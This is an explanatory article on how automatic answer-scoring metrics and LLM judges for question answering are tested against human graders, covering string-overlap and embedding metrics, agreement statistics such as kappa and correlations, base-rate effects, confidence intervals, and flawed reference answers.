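# Testing question-answering metrics against human judgement on text, image and video benchmarks

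## How an answer-scoring metric is tested against human graders

In question answering, a computer system receives a question and returns an answer in words. The question may concern a passage of text, a photograph or scanned page, or a video clip, and researchers have built separate benchmarks for each. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with one or more reference answers that its makers recorded as correct. Some benchmarks provide a list of options, so scoring only requires comparing letters. In open question answering, the system writes its own response without options, so the same fact may appear as a number, a short phrase, or within a longer paragraph.

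People can usually tell whether a model's response is right, but having them read every response from every new model is impractical. Benchmarks therefore use a metric, an automatic method that compares the response with a reference answer and returns a score. The accuracy that a benchmark reports depends on both the model and the metric, so a bad metric can make a good model look poor. Testing how far a metric can be trusted is called meta-evaluation, and researchers usually do it by comparing the metric's scores with human verdicts on the same responses.

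*MemLens* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 789 questions about long conversations, and most of the questions depend on images. The correct answers include counts, dates, sums of money, ranked lists and refusals to answer, and models often gave their answers within several sentences of reasoning. Because such responses are hard to score by string comparison, the team replaced it as the main metric with grading by a language model. They then needed human judgements to check that the model graded accurately.

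### The steps of the test

*Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) is a recent example of the whole procedure, applied to text questions. Balamurali and Cheng put 600 questions to five language models, producing 3,000 responses. The questions came from five benchmarks, 120 from each, that range from quiz trivia to medical examinations. Three annotators marked, yes or no, whether each response matched the reference answer, and the majority decided. Balamurali and Cheng then ran nine metrics on the same responses and calculated how often each metric agreed with the human verdict.

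Researchers make choices at every step. Balamurali and Cheng picked their questions by hand to cover a range of topics. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) drew 301 questions at random from a test set of 3,610, which gives a fairer picture of that benchmark but not of others. They collected answers from twelve systems and had 1,490 question-and-answer pairs after merging duplicates. The number of systems matters because systems phrase their answers differently, and a metric that works on one system's terse answers may do worse on another's long ones.

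Human grading procedures also vary. Kamalloo and colleagues hid from their two annotators which system had produced each answer, let them use a search engine, and brought in a third person for the 202 pairs on which they disagreed. For *SMILE*, a study that covers text, images and video, Kendre, Xu and colleagues (2025) had four annotators rate each response as clearly incorrect, unclear or clearly correct, then counted "unclear" as wrong. Graders may also be told either to look for a match with the reference or to judge whether the answer is true. This labour keeps samples small. Kendre and colleagues had 225 responses, 25 from each of nine benchmarks, so each response accounts for four percentage points of the result on its benchmark.

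The simplest measure of agreement between a metric and human graders is the share of responses on which they give the same verdict. Many studies instead report a correlation coefficient, which is near 1 when the metric gives higher scores to the responses that people rate higher, and near 0 when the metric's scores and the human ratings are unrelated.

### How the metrics compute a score

The oldest methods compare strings. Exact match accepts a response only if it is identical to a reference after simple clean-up. The usual version comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about text passages. Its official scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, converts both strings to lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. Even humans scored only 77.0% on exact match when *SQuAD* treated one human answer to each question as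 the response and the other human answers as references. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

Containment, which some papers call easy match, accepts a response if a reference answer appears anywhere inside it, so a response written as a full sentence can still be marked correct. The check may compare characters or whole words, and the difference is large for short references.

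Token F1 gives partial credit. A token is, for this purpose, a word left over after clean-up. Let *k* be the number of words that response and reference share (a repeated word counts as often as it occurs in both), *m* the number of words in the response and *n* the number in the reference. Precision is the shared part of the response, *P* = *k*/*m*, and recall the shared part of the reference, *R* = *k*/*n*. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

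$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2k}{m+n}$$

If a question has several reference answers, the script computes the score against each and keeps the highest. The score does not depend on word order or on the question. Human answers in SQuAD scored 86.8% on token F1, almost ten points higher than on exact match.

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR follow the same idea but consider more than single words. BLEU measures what share of the response's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) also occur in the reference, for each *n* from one up to a chosen maximum, and combines the shares in a geometric mean. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and uses its length to calculate precision, recall and an F-score. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms and words with a common stem, and gives recall more weight than precision. None of the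 three originated in question answering. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, trace BLEU and METEOR to machine translation and ROUGE to summarisation. They point out that the first tests of such metrics used different tasks, datasets and statistics, so a good correlation in one test is little evidence of a good correlation in another.

Embedding metrics compare meanings rather than spellings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTScore, the best known of these metrics, runs the response and the reference separately through BERT, a 2018 language model that produces an embedding for each word in context. It then matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and combines the similarities into an F-score. Other metrics make one embedding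 for the whole response and one for the whole reference, then take the cosine of the angle between them. Embedding metrics can therefore give "kitten" some credit when the reference is "cat". But Kendre and colleagues give the example of "The cat is on a chair" and "The cat is under a chair", which are close in overall meaning but give different answers to a question about where the cat is.

Another group of metrics learns to grade answers directly. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT model on about 9,000 human judgements of whether a response could stand in for the reference. Their classifier, BEM, takes the question and both answers and predicts whether the answers are equivalent. Balamurali and Cheng used a model others had trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding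 whether one text follows from another. They combined a containment check with the model's probability that the question and response together entail the question and reference.

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the question, the reference and the response and assesses whether the response is correct. Kamalloo and colleagues used a simple prompt that listed these three items and asked whether the response was correct. Kendre and colleagues asked for a yes or no and a score from 0 to 5, and told the judge to accept synonyms and paraphrases. LLM judges handle rewording better than the methods above, but they cost more per answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) collects evidence that they are also biased towards long responses, tidy formatting and the output of related models.

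### A worked example

One question in Kendre and colleagues' material is "What is the Conversion Rate for Event?", with the reference answer "8". If a system replied "The conversion rate for Event is 8", any human grader would accept it. Clean-up removes "The" and leaves six words, one of which matches the one-word reference. Precision is therefore 1/6, recall is 1, and token F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. The table also includes the bare answer and two wrong ones.

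| Response | Right? | Exact match | Containment, characters | Containment, whole words | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The conversion rate for Event is 8 | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| The conversion rate for Event is 18 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| It rose from 8 to 12 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

Exact match rejects the second response, which is correct, and token F1 gives it a low mark. Both are strict errors, in which a metric rejects or marks down a correct response. The character-level check accepts "18" because the string contains an "8". This is a lenient error, in which a metric gives full or partial credit to a wrong response. Matching whole words fixes this case but not the last one, where the reference appears as the old value. Token F1 gives the last response the same score as the second. Ren and colleagues warn that containment has the same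 weakness on a larger scale, because a model that writes out its reasoning may mention the reference string before reaching a different answer.

LLM judges also make both kinds of error, but in different cases. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real estate, a judge was too strict when it rejected correct lists whose items were in reverse order, and too lenient when it accepted answers to "how many" questions that listed the items without giving the number. *ReCoQA* went back to exact match, which rejects few correct answers when the references are precise values from a database-like task, as they were here.

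### From a score to a verdict

Exact match and containment mark each response as right or wrong. Token F1, the n-gram metrics and the embedding metrics give each response a score between 0 and 1. Computing accuracy from these scores requires choosing a threshold above which a response counts as correct, and that choice can determine the outcome of the test against human graders.

Balamurali and Cheng set the threshold at 0.5 for all such metrics. When the reference is one word, a response of *m* words that contains it has a token F1 of 2/(*m*+1). A two-word response scores 0.67 and passes, but a three-word response scores exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, and every longer response fails even if it is correct. In their test, token F1 agreed with the human graders on only 28.5% of responses. The statistics they report for it imply that it accepted about 42 of the 3,000 responses,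 all correctly, and rejected over 2,100 that people had accepted. Practically all the disagreement therefore consists of strict errors, and much of it arises because a full sentence can hardly score above 0.5 on word overlap when the reference is a word or two.

Kendre and colleagues set their threshold at 0.67 by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bins, numbered 0 to 5, and counting the top two as correct, in line with the common practice of treating a judge's 4 or 5 as a pass. On the full test set of TGIF, a benchmark of questions about short animated clips, none of the responses reached this threshold on ROUGE-L, while 99.9% did on BERTScore. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that served as judge, accepted 70.5%. Scores from the two metrics evidently fall in different parts of the range, so the same threshold produces very different pass rates. A correlation coefficient avoids this problem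 because it is calculated from the raw scores, but it doesn't settle what a benchmark should report as accuracy.

### Where the test comes from

From 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, held a yearly evaluation of systems that returned short snippets of text in answer to factual questions. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, explained why its human verdicts were hard to reuse. A search engine returns documents with identifiers, so a later experiment can look up whether a judge found a document relevant. Answers have no identifiers, two systems seldom return the same string, and a program cannot easily tell whether the difference between a new string and an old one affects correctness. Bulian and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with the same observation. TREC's partial remedy,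 according to its *Question Answering Collections* page, was a set of answer patterns for each question, with a script that accepted any string that matched one. TREC also used the terms "strict" and "lenient", but for two ways of counting right answers that the cited document did not support. Voorhees and Tice also found that human assessors legitimately disagreed about what answers a question, but that the comparison between systems stayed stable despite this.

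*Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) compares metrics on three datasets. NarrativeQA asks about the plots of books and films, and models write the answer themselves. SemEval-2018 Task 11 asks common-sense questions about everyday situations. It was a multiple-choice test, but the researchers removed the options and kept the correct choice as the reference answer. ROPES asks about causes and effects, and the model copies its answer from the passage. The researchers trained one model for each dataset and discarded every response that matched its reference exactly, because any metric scores those correctly. From the rest, they took 500 responses for NarrativeQA, 300 for SemEval and 500 for ROPES. Two of the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how closely each response captured the information in the reference. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation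 between the average of their ratings and some of the metrics.

| Metric | NarrativeQA | SemEval | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | – |
| BLEU, single words | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Token F1 | – | – | 0.59 |

The n-gram metrics did tolerably on NarrativeQA and clearly worse on SemEval, where answers are freer and share fewer words with the passage. Chen and colleagues concluded that the metrics then available suited existing datasets but would hold back the design of harder ones. BERTScore, then new, did worse than the best older metric on all three datasets. One reason the metrics fall short is that they don't take the passage into account. When a NarrativeQA question asked who comes to pick up a package, the model answered "two men" where the references had "drug dealers". The story makes clear that these are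 the same people, and the human rating was 5 out of 5, but ROUGE-L and METEOR both gave 0.

ROPES produced the opposite error. Its questions usually name two possible answers that share most of their words, so a wrong response overlaps heavily with the right one. For the reference "tip B" and the response "tip A", the human rating was 1 and token F1 was 0.66. F1 would have been 0.5, but the standard clean-up deletes the "A" as an article and compares "tip" with "tip b".

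The filtering makes these correlations hard to compare with later ones. After it removed exact matches, about 400 of the 500 ROPES responses had the lowest rating. Keeping the exact matches would probably have raised the correlations for every metric in the table. Chen and colleagues recommended METEOR for free-form answers, but they tested only one model per dataset, from a generation of systems that answered in a few words.

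## Measures of agreement between a metric and human graders

Balamurali and Cheng reported how often each metric matched the human verdict, while Chen and colleagues reported rank correlations. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, and each omits different information. The choice of measure usually depends on the type of score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used LLM judges, and describes Cohen's kappa as common for categorical scores and correlation as common for continuous ones.

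### Statistics for right-or-wrong verdicts

When the metric and the human graders both mark every response right or wrong, four counts describe the whole outcome. Let *a* be the number of responses that both accept and *d* the number that both reject. Let *b* be the number of lenient errors and *c* the number of strict errors. The total is *n*. Raw agreement is the share of matching verdicts:

$$p_o = \frac{a+d}{n}$$

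Raw agreement does not distinguish strict errors from lenient ones or account for how easy agreement was. If humans mark 90% of the responses correct, a program that accepts every response agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares raw agreement with the agreement one would expect if the metric and the humans kept their overall acceptance rates but handed out their verdicts at random:

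$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}{n^2}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative below that. Swapping the metric and the humans leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the metric was stricter or more lenient than the humans. With more than two possible marks, unweighted kappa counts a near miss as heavily as a complete reversal, so researchers often use a weighted version that counts larger gaps more.

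Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with categories or ordered marks. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, write it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between two grades of the same response, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between two grades drawn at random from the pool of all grades. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. It is 0 or 1 for right-or-wrong verdicts, and can grow with the distance between marks on a scale. Alpha pools everyone's grades to estimate chance agreement, whereas kappa keeps each grader's acceptance rate separate. The two measures usually give similar results with two graders and a large sample. Alpha is also symmetric, and a single low value doesn't show which grader differs from the others.

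Balanced error treats the human verdict as the truth and averages two error rates, the share of correct responses that the metric rejects and the share of wrong responses that it accepts:

$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{a+c} + \frac{b}{b+d}\right)$$

A perfect metric has a balanced error of 0, and one that gives every response the same verdict has 0.5. Balanced error gives equal weight to the responses that human graders judged correct and those they judged incorrect, however rare either kind is, so it does not predict how many mistakes the metric will make on a particular benchmark.

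### Statistics for graded scores

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points fall along a straight line when one plots the metric's scores *x* against the human scores *y*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The formula subtracts the mean from each set of scores and divides by its spread, so *r* contains no information about either. Suppose humans give three responses 0, 0.5 and 1, and a metric gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the metric's average is 0.7 and the humans' is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the metric would pass all three responses, including the one the humans scored 0. A high correlation therefore shows that the metric puts responses in roughly the right order, at roughly the right relative distances, but not that the accuracy a benchmark computes from the scores is right.

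The correlation is undefined if a metric gives every response the same score, because every difference from the mean is 0 and the formula divides 0 by 0. This differs from a correlation of 0, which means that the scores vary but have no linear relation to the human ones. Exact match gives identical scores when every response is a full sentence and every reference is a single word, since it rejects them all. The correlation is also undefined when the graders accept every response, whatever the metric does. Both cases are more likely in small samples, such as the 25 responses per benchmark that Kendre and colleagues graded. Recording an undefined correlation as 0, or leaving the benchmark out of an average, can by itself change the order of the metrics.

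Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks instead of scores, with tied responses sharing the average of their ranks. It rewards any consistent ordering, straight line or not, and ignores how far apart the scores are. Kendall's tau-b compares responses two at a time. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the metric and the humans put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. Let *T<sub>x</sub>* count the pairs that only the metric ties, and *T<sub>y</sub>* the pairs that only the humans tie:

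$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b are undefined for a constant metric, for the same reason as Pearson's *r*. When humans only mark responses right or wrong, many responses tie, while a metric like BERTScore hardly ever gives two responses the same score. Tau-b then cannot reach 1, even if the metric ranks every correct response above every wrong one. For a large sample in which a share *p* of the responses is correct, the highest possible tau-b for such a metric is √(2*p*(1−*p*)), or 0.71 when half are correct and 0.42 when 90% are. The highest possible rho is √(3*p*(1−*p*)), or 0.87 and 0.52 in the same two cases. Exact match and yes-or-no LLM judges also produce ties and can reach 1, so a table of rank correlations that mixes both kinds of metric favours the yes-or-no ones.

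AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by comparing only correct responses with wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and a constant metric gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold, so it doesn't show whether a usable threshold is known in advance. A metric that scores wrong responses at 0.90 and correct ones at 0.91 has an AUROC of 1, but would pass every response at the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.67 in the previous section. Like balanced error, AUROC is undefined if the sample contains no wrong responses.

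### The effect of the base rate

Suppose a metric accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and it grades 1,000 responses, of which 900 are correct. It accepts 810 of the correct responses and rejects 90. It accepts 20 of the 100 wrong responses and rejects 80. Raw agreement is (810 + 80)/1,000, or 89%. The humans accept 90% of the responses and the metric accepts 83%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.764, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764)/(1 − 0.764), or about 0.53.

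If 500 of the 1,000 responses are correct instead, and the metric accepts 450 of them and 100 of the wrong ones, raw agreement falls to 85%, chance agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.70. The metric's error rates are the same as before. Only the base rate, the share of responses that humans judge correct, has changed, and that change lowered raw agreement but raised kappa.

| Responses that are correct | Agreement if everything is accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pearson's *r* | Balanced error |
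|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 89.8% | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

When the metric and the human graders both give right-or-wrong verdicts, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau-b equal Pearson's *r*, so switching between them does not help. Balanced error stays at 0.15 and AUROC at 0.85 in every row. The second row also shows how misleading the ceiling on tau-b can be. This metric, with error rates of 10% and 20%, gets a tau-b of 0.56, while a graded metric that ranks every response perfectly gets at most 0.42.

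Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa when ratings are unbalanced. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and kappa can collapse on such sets while raw agreement stays high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal judgments, raises the same objection. Where one rating dominated, small changes moved kappa over a wide range, even below zero, whereas kappa was 0.91 on counts that were well spread. But *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) chose kappa over the F1 score for classification because its ratings would be unbalanced. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the gap between raw agreement and kappa separately, as "kappa deflation", and interprets it as the amount by which raw agreement overstates a judge's ability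 to discriminate.

The critics are right that a low kappa on a skewed sample needn't mean a bad metric, but their replacements have a worse fault. They can rank a program that accepts every response above a metric that catches four out of five wrong ones. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* reports two of these replacements, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is 2*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1, and AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as one verdict comes to dominate. In the 90% row, the metric gets a PABAK of 0.78 and an AC1 of 0.86, while the program that accepts everything gets 0.80 and 0.89. Kappa gives that program 0. It is safest to publish the four counts, from which a reader can calculate any of these statistics.

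The current version of *LEGAL-UQA* (Faisal, Yousaf and colleagues, 2024) compares an automatic judge called JEV with human graders. The benchmark has 619 questions about Pakistan's constitution in English and Urdu. Nine models answered 124 of the questions in Urdu, which gave 1,116 responses. Two proficient Urdu speakers graded each response, and a third settled disagreements. JEV, which returns a score instead of written text, graded the same responses with a threshold of 0.5. It matched the human grade on 995 of them, or 89.16%, with a kappa of 0.336. But the humans had accepted 1,067 responses, so marking every response correct would have matched the human grade on 95.61%.

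| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| JEV accepts | 958 | 12 |
| JEV rejects | 109 | 37 |

JEV accepted 89.8% of the correct responses and rejected 75.5% of the wrong ones. Its balanced error is therefore 17.4%, compared with 50% for always answering "correct". If half of the responses had been correct and JEV had kept these error rates, raw agreement would have been about 83% and kappa 0.65, close to the imaginary metric above. The base rate is therefore a large part of why the actual kappa is only 0.336. JEV is still not a good substitute for graders on this material, because people had accepted 109 of the 146 responses it rejected.

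The results for single models show the same effect. On the responses of mT5, an older and weaker model that got 74.19% of the questions right, JEV's raw agreement was the lowest of the nine models, at 79.84%, but its kappa was the highest, at 0.527. On the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of which graders rejected only one, raw agreement was the highest, at 94.35%, but kappa was only fourth highest, at 0.211. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash rank near the bottom on both measures. Since mT5 supplied 32 of the 49 wrong responses, the 75.5% mostly reflects that model's mistakes.

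Faisal and colleagues also tried other thresholds and found that 0.20 raised agreement to 96.15% and kappa to 0.578. They point out that they chose this threshold using the same grades they evaluated it on, so the improvement may not carry over to new responses.

### Human agreement as a yardstick

Even with a sound statistic, deciding what value is good enough is hard. A widely used scale from 1977 calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", regardless of the task or the base rate. An alternative is to compare the metric's agreement with human graders to the graders' agreement with one another. If two careful graders reach 0.80, it makes little sense to require 0.95 from a metric.

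*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for LLM judges. It contains 1,994 responses to questions from six datasets, four of text and two of PDF documents. Three annotators scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 LLM judges scored the same responses against the reference answers. Each judge graded every response twice, with the order of the reference and the response swapped the second time, and the judge's score for that response was the average of the two grades.

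A judge first had to reach Pearson's *r* of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 did. For those, Han and colleagues calculated kappa between the judge and each annotator and averaged the three values. Kappa between the annotators themselves averaged 0.801. They expressed a judge's distance from the human level as

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

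where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of kappa over the three pairs of annotators. They called the 23 judges with *z* between −1 and 1 "human-like" and four with *z* above 1 "super-consistent". These 27 passed, and nine judges that had met the correlation requirement did not. GPT-4o, for instance, had an *r* of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728.

Han and colleagues justify the kappa test with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and gets an *r* of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. No judge in their results shows this pattern. The five judges with the highest correlations also have the five highest kappas, so in practice the kappa test mostly applied a stricter cutoff to the same ranking.

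The categories depend on a standard deviation over only three pairs of people, which is a rough estimate. With a limit of 1.5 instead of 1, none of the judges is super-consistent. The published *z* scores also don't follow from the human average of 0.801. One judge has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below that average, but a *z* of +0.61, and the scores as a whole imply a human average of about 0.78. Han and colleagues explain that the human average shifts with the judge in the group, but their formula uses only pairs of humans, which no judge can affect.

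When applied to *z*, "more consistent than humans" means that the judge agrees with individual people more than they agree with one another, not that it repeats its own verdicts more reliably. For example, suppose half of the responses are correct and each grader gives the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two graders then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of responses, a kappa of 0.64. A judge that is always right agrees with each grader on 90%, a kappa of 0.80. The judge's kappa is higher because only the grader makes mistakes in that comparison, while both people make mistakes when two graders are compared.

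Han and colleagues leave open whether their four judges are more reliable than a single annotator or flatten distinctions on which people reasonably differ. The answer depends on why the annotators disagreed. If one of them overlooked a date, the disagreement is noise that a judge should remove. But if they differed over whether an incomplete answer deserves half a point, there may be no single right verdict. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these cases. Repeatability doesn't settle the question either, since *Reliability without Validity* found judges that gave nearly the same verdicts on every run while strongly favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt.

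*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether adding an LLM judge would be better than adding another human grader. The test needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 items. It sets one grader aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or the excluded grader agrees with more of the remaining graders. A tie counts for both. With three graders and right-or-wrong verdicts, an item therefore favours one over the other only if the judge and the excluded grader differ and the other two graders agree.

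Let ρ<sup>f</sup> be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent grader, and ρ<sup>h</sup> the share on which the grader does at least as well as the judge. The judge wins against that grader if a paired *t*-test shows that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The procedure repeats this test for every grader and corrects for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the graders. The margin ε allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

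On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt. The results depend heavily on the margin. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. At 0.2, a judge that loses to an expert on 15% of items and wins on 5% can pass if the sample is large enough. The base rate also matters. On one part of a summarisation dataset, humans had given the top mark 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B did by far the best there because it gave top marks about as often. Its correlation with the human scores on the whole dataset was only 0.12.

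Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when grades are categories, the best possible judge under their test always returns the graders' majority vote. Under this test, then, a judge should ideally agree with people more than they agree with each other. Its successor, *AltRA-Test*, supports this with simulations. It draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's, and passes the judge if Krippendorff's alpha does not fall by more than a tenth of the existing disagreement, 1 − α. Simulated judges that were more accurate than the simulated humans passed 98% of the time, but only 3% of the time when Omar and colleagues required the judge to be indistinguishable from a human, because it then also failed if it raised agreement too much. That makes similarity to a human grader a poor requirement if the aim is correct grades.

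On real data, with 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The replacement raised alpha in 49 of those. One image dataset had independently known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This check is not possible where humans define the right answer. Neither test can detect an error that the judge and the graders share.

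### Confidence intervals

All these statistics come from samples, and a different draw of questions would give different values. The usual interval for a correlation relies on the Fisher transformation. Correlations near 1 have a lopsided distribution, because they can fall a long way but hardly rise. The function arctanh stretches the scale so that the distribution becomes roughly normal. One adds and subtracts the margin there and converts back with tanh:

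$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm 1.96\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{n-b}}\right)$$

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) lists the constants for 95% intervals of this kind: *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 for Pearson's *r*, *b* = 3 and *c* = √(1 + *r*²/2) for Spearman's rho, and *b* = 4 and *c* = √0.437 for Kendall's tau. A Pearson correlation of 0.80 has an interval from 0.74 to 0.84 with 200 responses, and from 0.59 to 0.91 with 25. With the 1,994 responses in *Judge's Verdict*, the interval is still 0.78 to 0.82. One judge in that paper passed the correlation test with 0.800 and another failed with 0.796, a difference that the data cannot support.

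The same formula gives intervals for the correlations that Chen and colleagues report. On SemEval, with 300 responses, METEOR's correlation of 0.64 has an interval of 0.56 to 0.71, and ROUGE-L's 0.57 has an interval of 0.48 to 0.65. The overlap doesn't prove that the metrics are equally good. Both scored the same responses, so a hard sample would lower both correlations together, and the comparison depends on how much the difference between them varies. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for this. It puts the two metrics' scores on a common scale, swaps them at random many times, and counts how often the swapped scores produce a gap between the correlations as large as the real one.

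The Fisher interval assumes normally distributed scores, which right-or-wrong verdicts never are. It also assumes independent observations, but grades are not independent when several systems answer the same questions, because an ambiguous question or a faulty reference can cause a grading error for every system at once. Faisal and colleagues warn that their 1,116 grades are not independent for this reason. With nine responses per question and an arbitrarily chosen correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same question, those grades would carry only about as much information as 330 independent ones.

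Bootstrapping can deal with both problems. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. When responses share questions, the researcher must draw whole questions and keep all the responses to each. When Faisal and colleagues compared models by token F1, they drew whole articles of the constitution instead of questions, because several questions could come from one article. GPT-5.4's lead of 2.75 points over Claude Sonnet 5 then had an interval from −1.74 to 7.38.

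Resampling only the questions still treats the systems as fixed, though people will use the metric on systems that don't exist yet. Deutsch and colleagues measured how much this matters on three sets of graded summaries. They split the systems and source documents in half, calculated a confidence interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. For correlations between scores on individual summaries, 95% intervals from resampling only the documents contained the correlation 62% to 73% of the time. Resampling the systems as well raised this to 88% to 93%. Fisher intervals always contained the correlation, but only because they were too wide to be useful.

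## What human graders are asked to judge: a match with the reference or the truth

The statistics in the previous section compare a metric with human verdicts, so their meaning depends on whether the graders checked that the response matched the reference or that it was true. Both kinds of verdict are called human judgement, and they usually agree because most references are right. When they differ, a metric can look accurate under one grading instruction and far too strict under the other.

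### Incomplete, outdated and wrong references

One question in Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, is what the city of Beijing was previously known as. The reference answer is "Peking". Kamalloo and colleagues showed their graders only the question and the answer, and counted "Jicheng", a much older name, as correct too. They also found a wrong reference, which gave "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico when the answer is "Mestizos". Other references are out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found a list that still gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, although Columbus has overtaken it.

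Graders who check facts will accept all three of these responses, but graders who compare them with the reference answers should reject them. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked for comparison when building EVOUNA, a collection of graded responses to Natural Questions and to TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Under their guidelines, graders judged whether a response was correct "according to the question and golden answers". Graders discarded questions whose references were garbled or whose answers change over time, but they kept references with purely factual errors and graded against them. In one such reference, *Star Wars* was a film before it was a book, although the novel came out first. Graders also kept the Ohio question, even though its answer changes over time.

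| Question | Reference | Response | Same answer? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier name of Beijing | Peking | Jicheng | no | yes |
| Largest ethnic group in Mexico | K'iche' | Mestizos | no | yes |
| Largest city in Ohio | Cleveland | Columbus | no | yes |
| Largest city in Ohio | Cleveland | Cleveland | yes | no |
| Where the greasers live in *The Outsiders* | Tulsa, Oklahoma | the East Side of town | no | yes |

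The greasers question comes from EVOUNA, where the graders marked the response "the East Side of town" incorrect. Both the reference and the response are acceptable, because the question doesn't specify whether the answer should be a city or a neighbourhood.

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 responses that people had accepted and exact match had rejected. About half meant the same as a reference, so a better comparison of meanings would accept them. But 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references, and another 21% answered questions with several possible answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. Even the best comparison with the references would reject many of the responses in these two groups.

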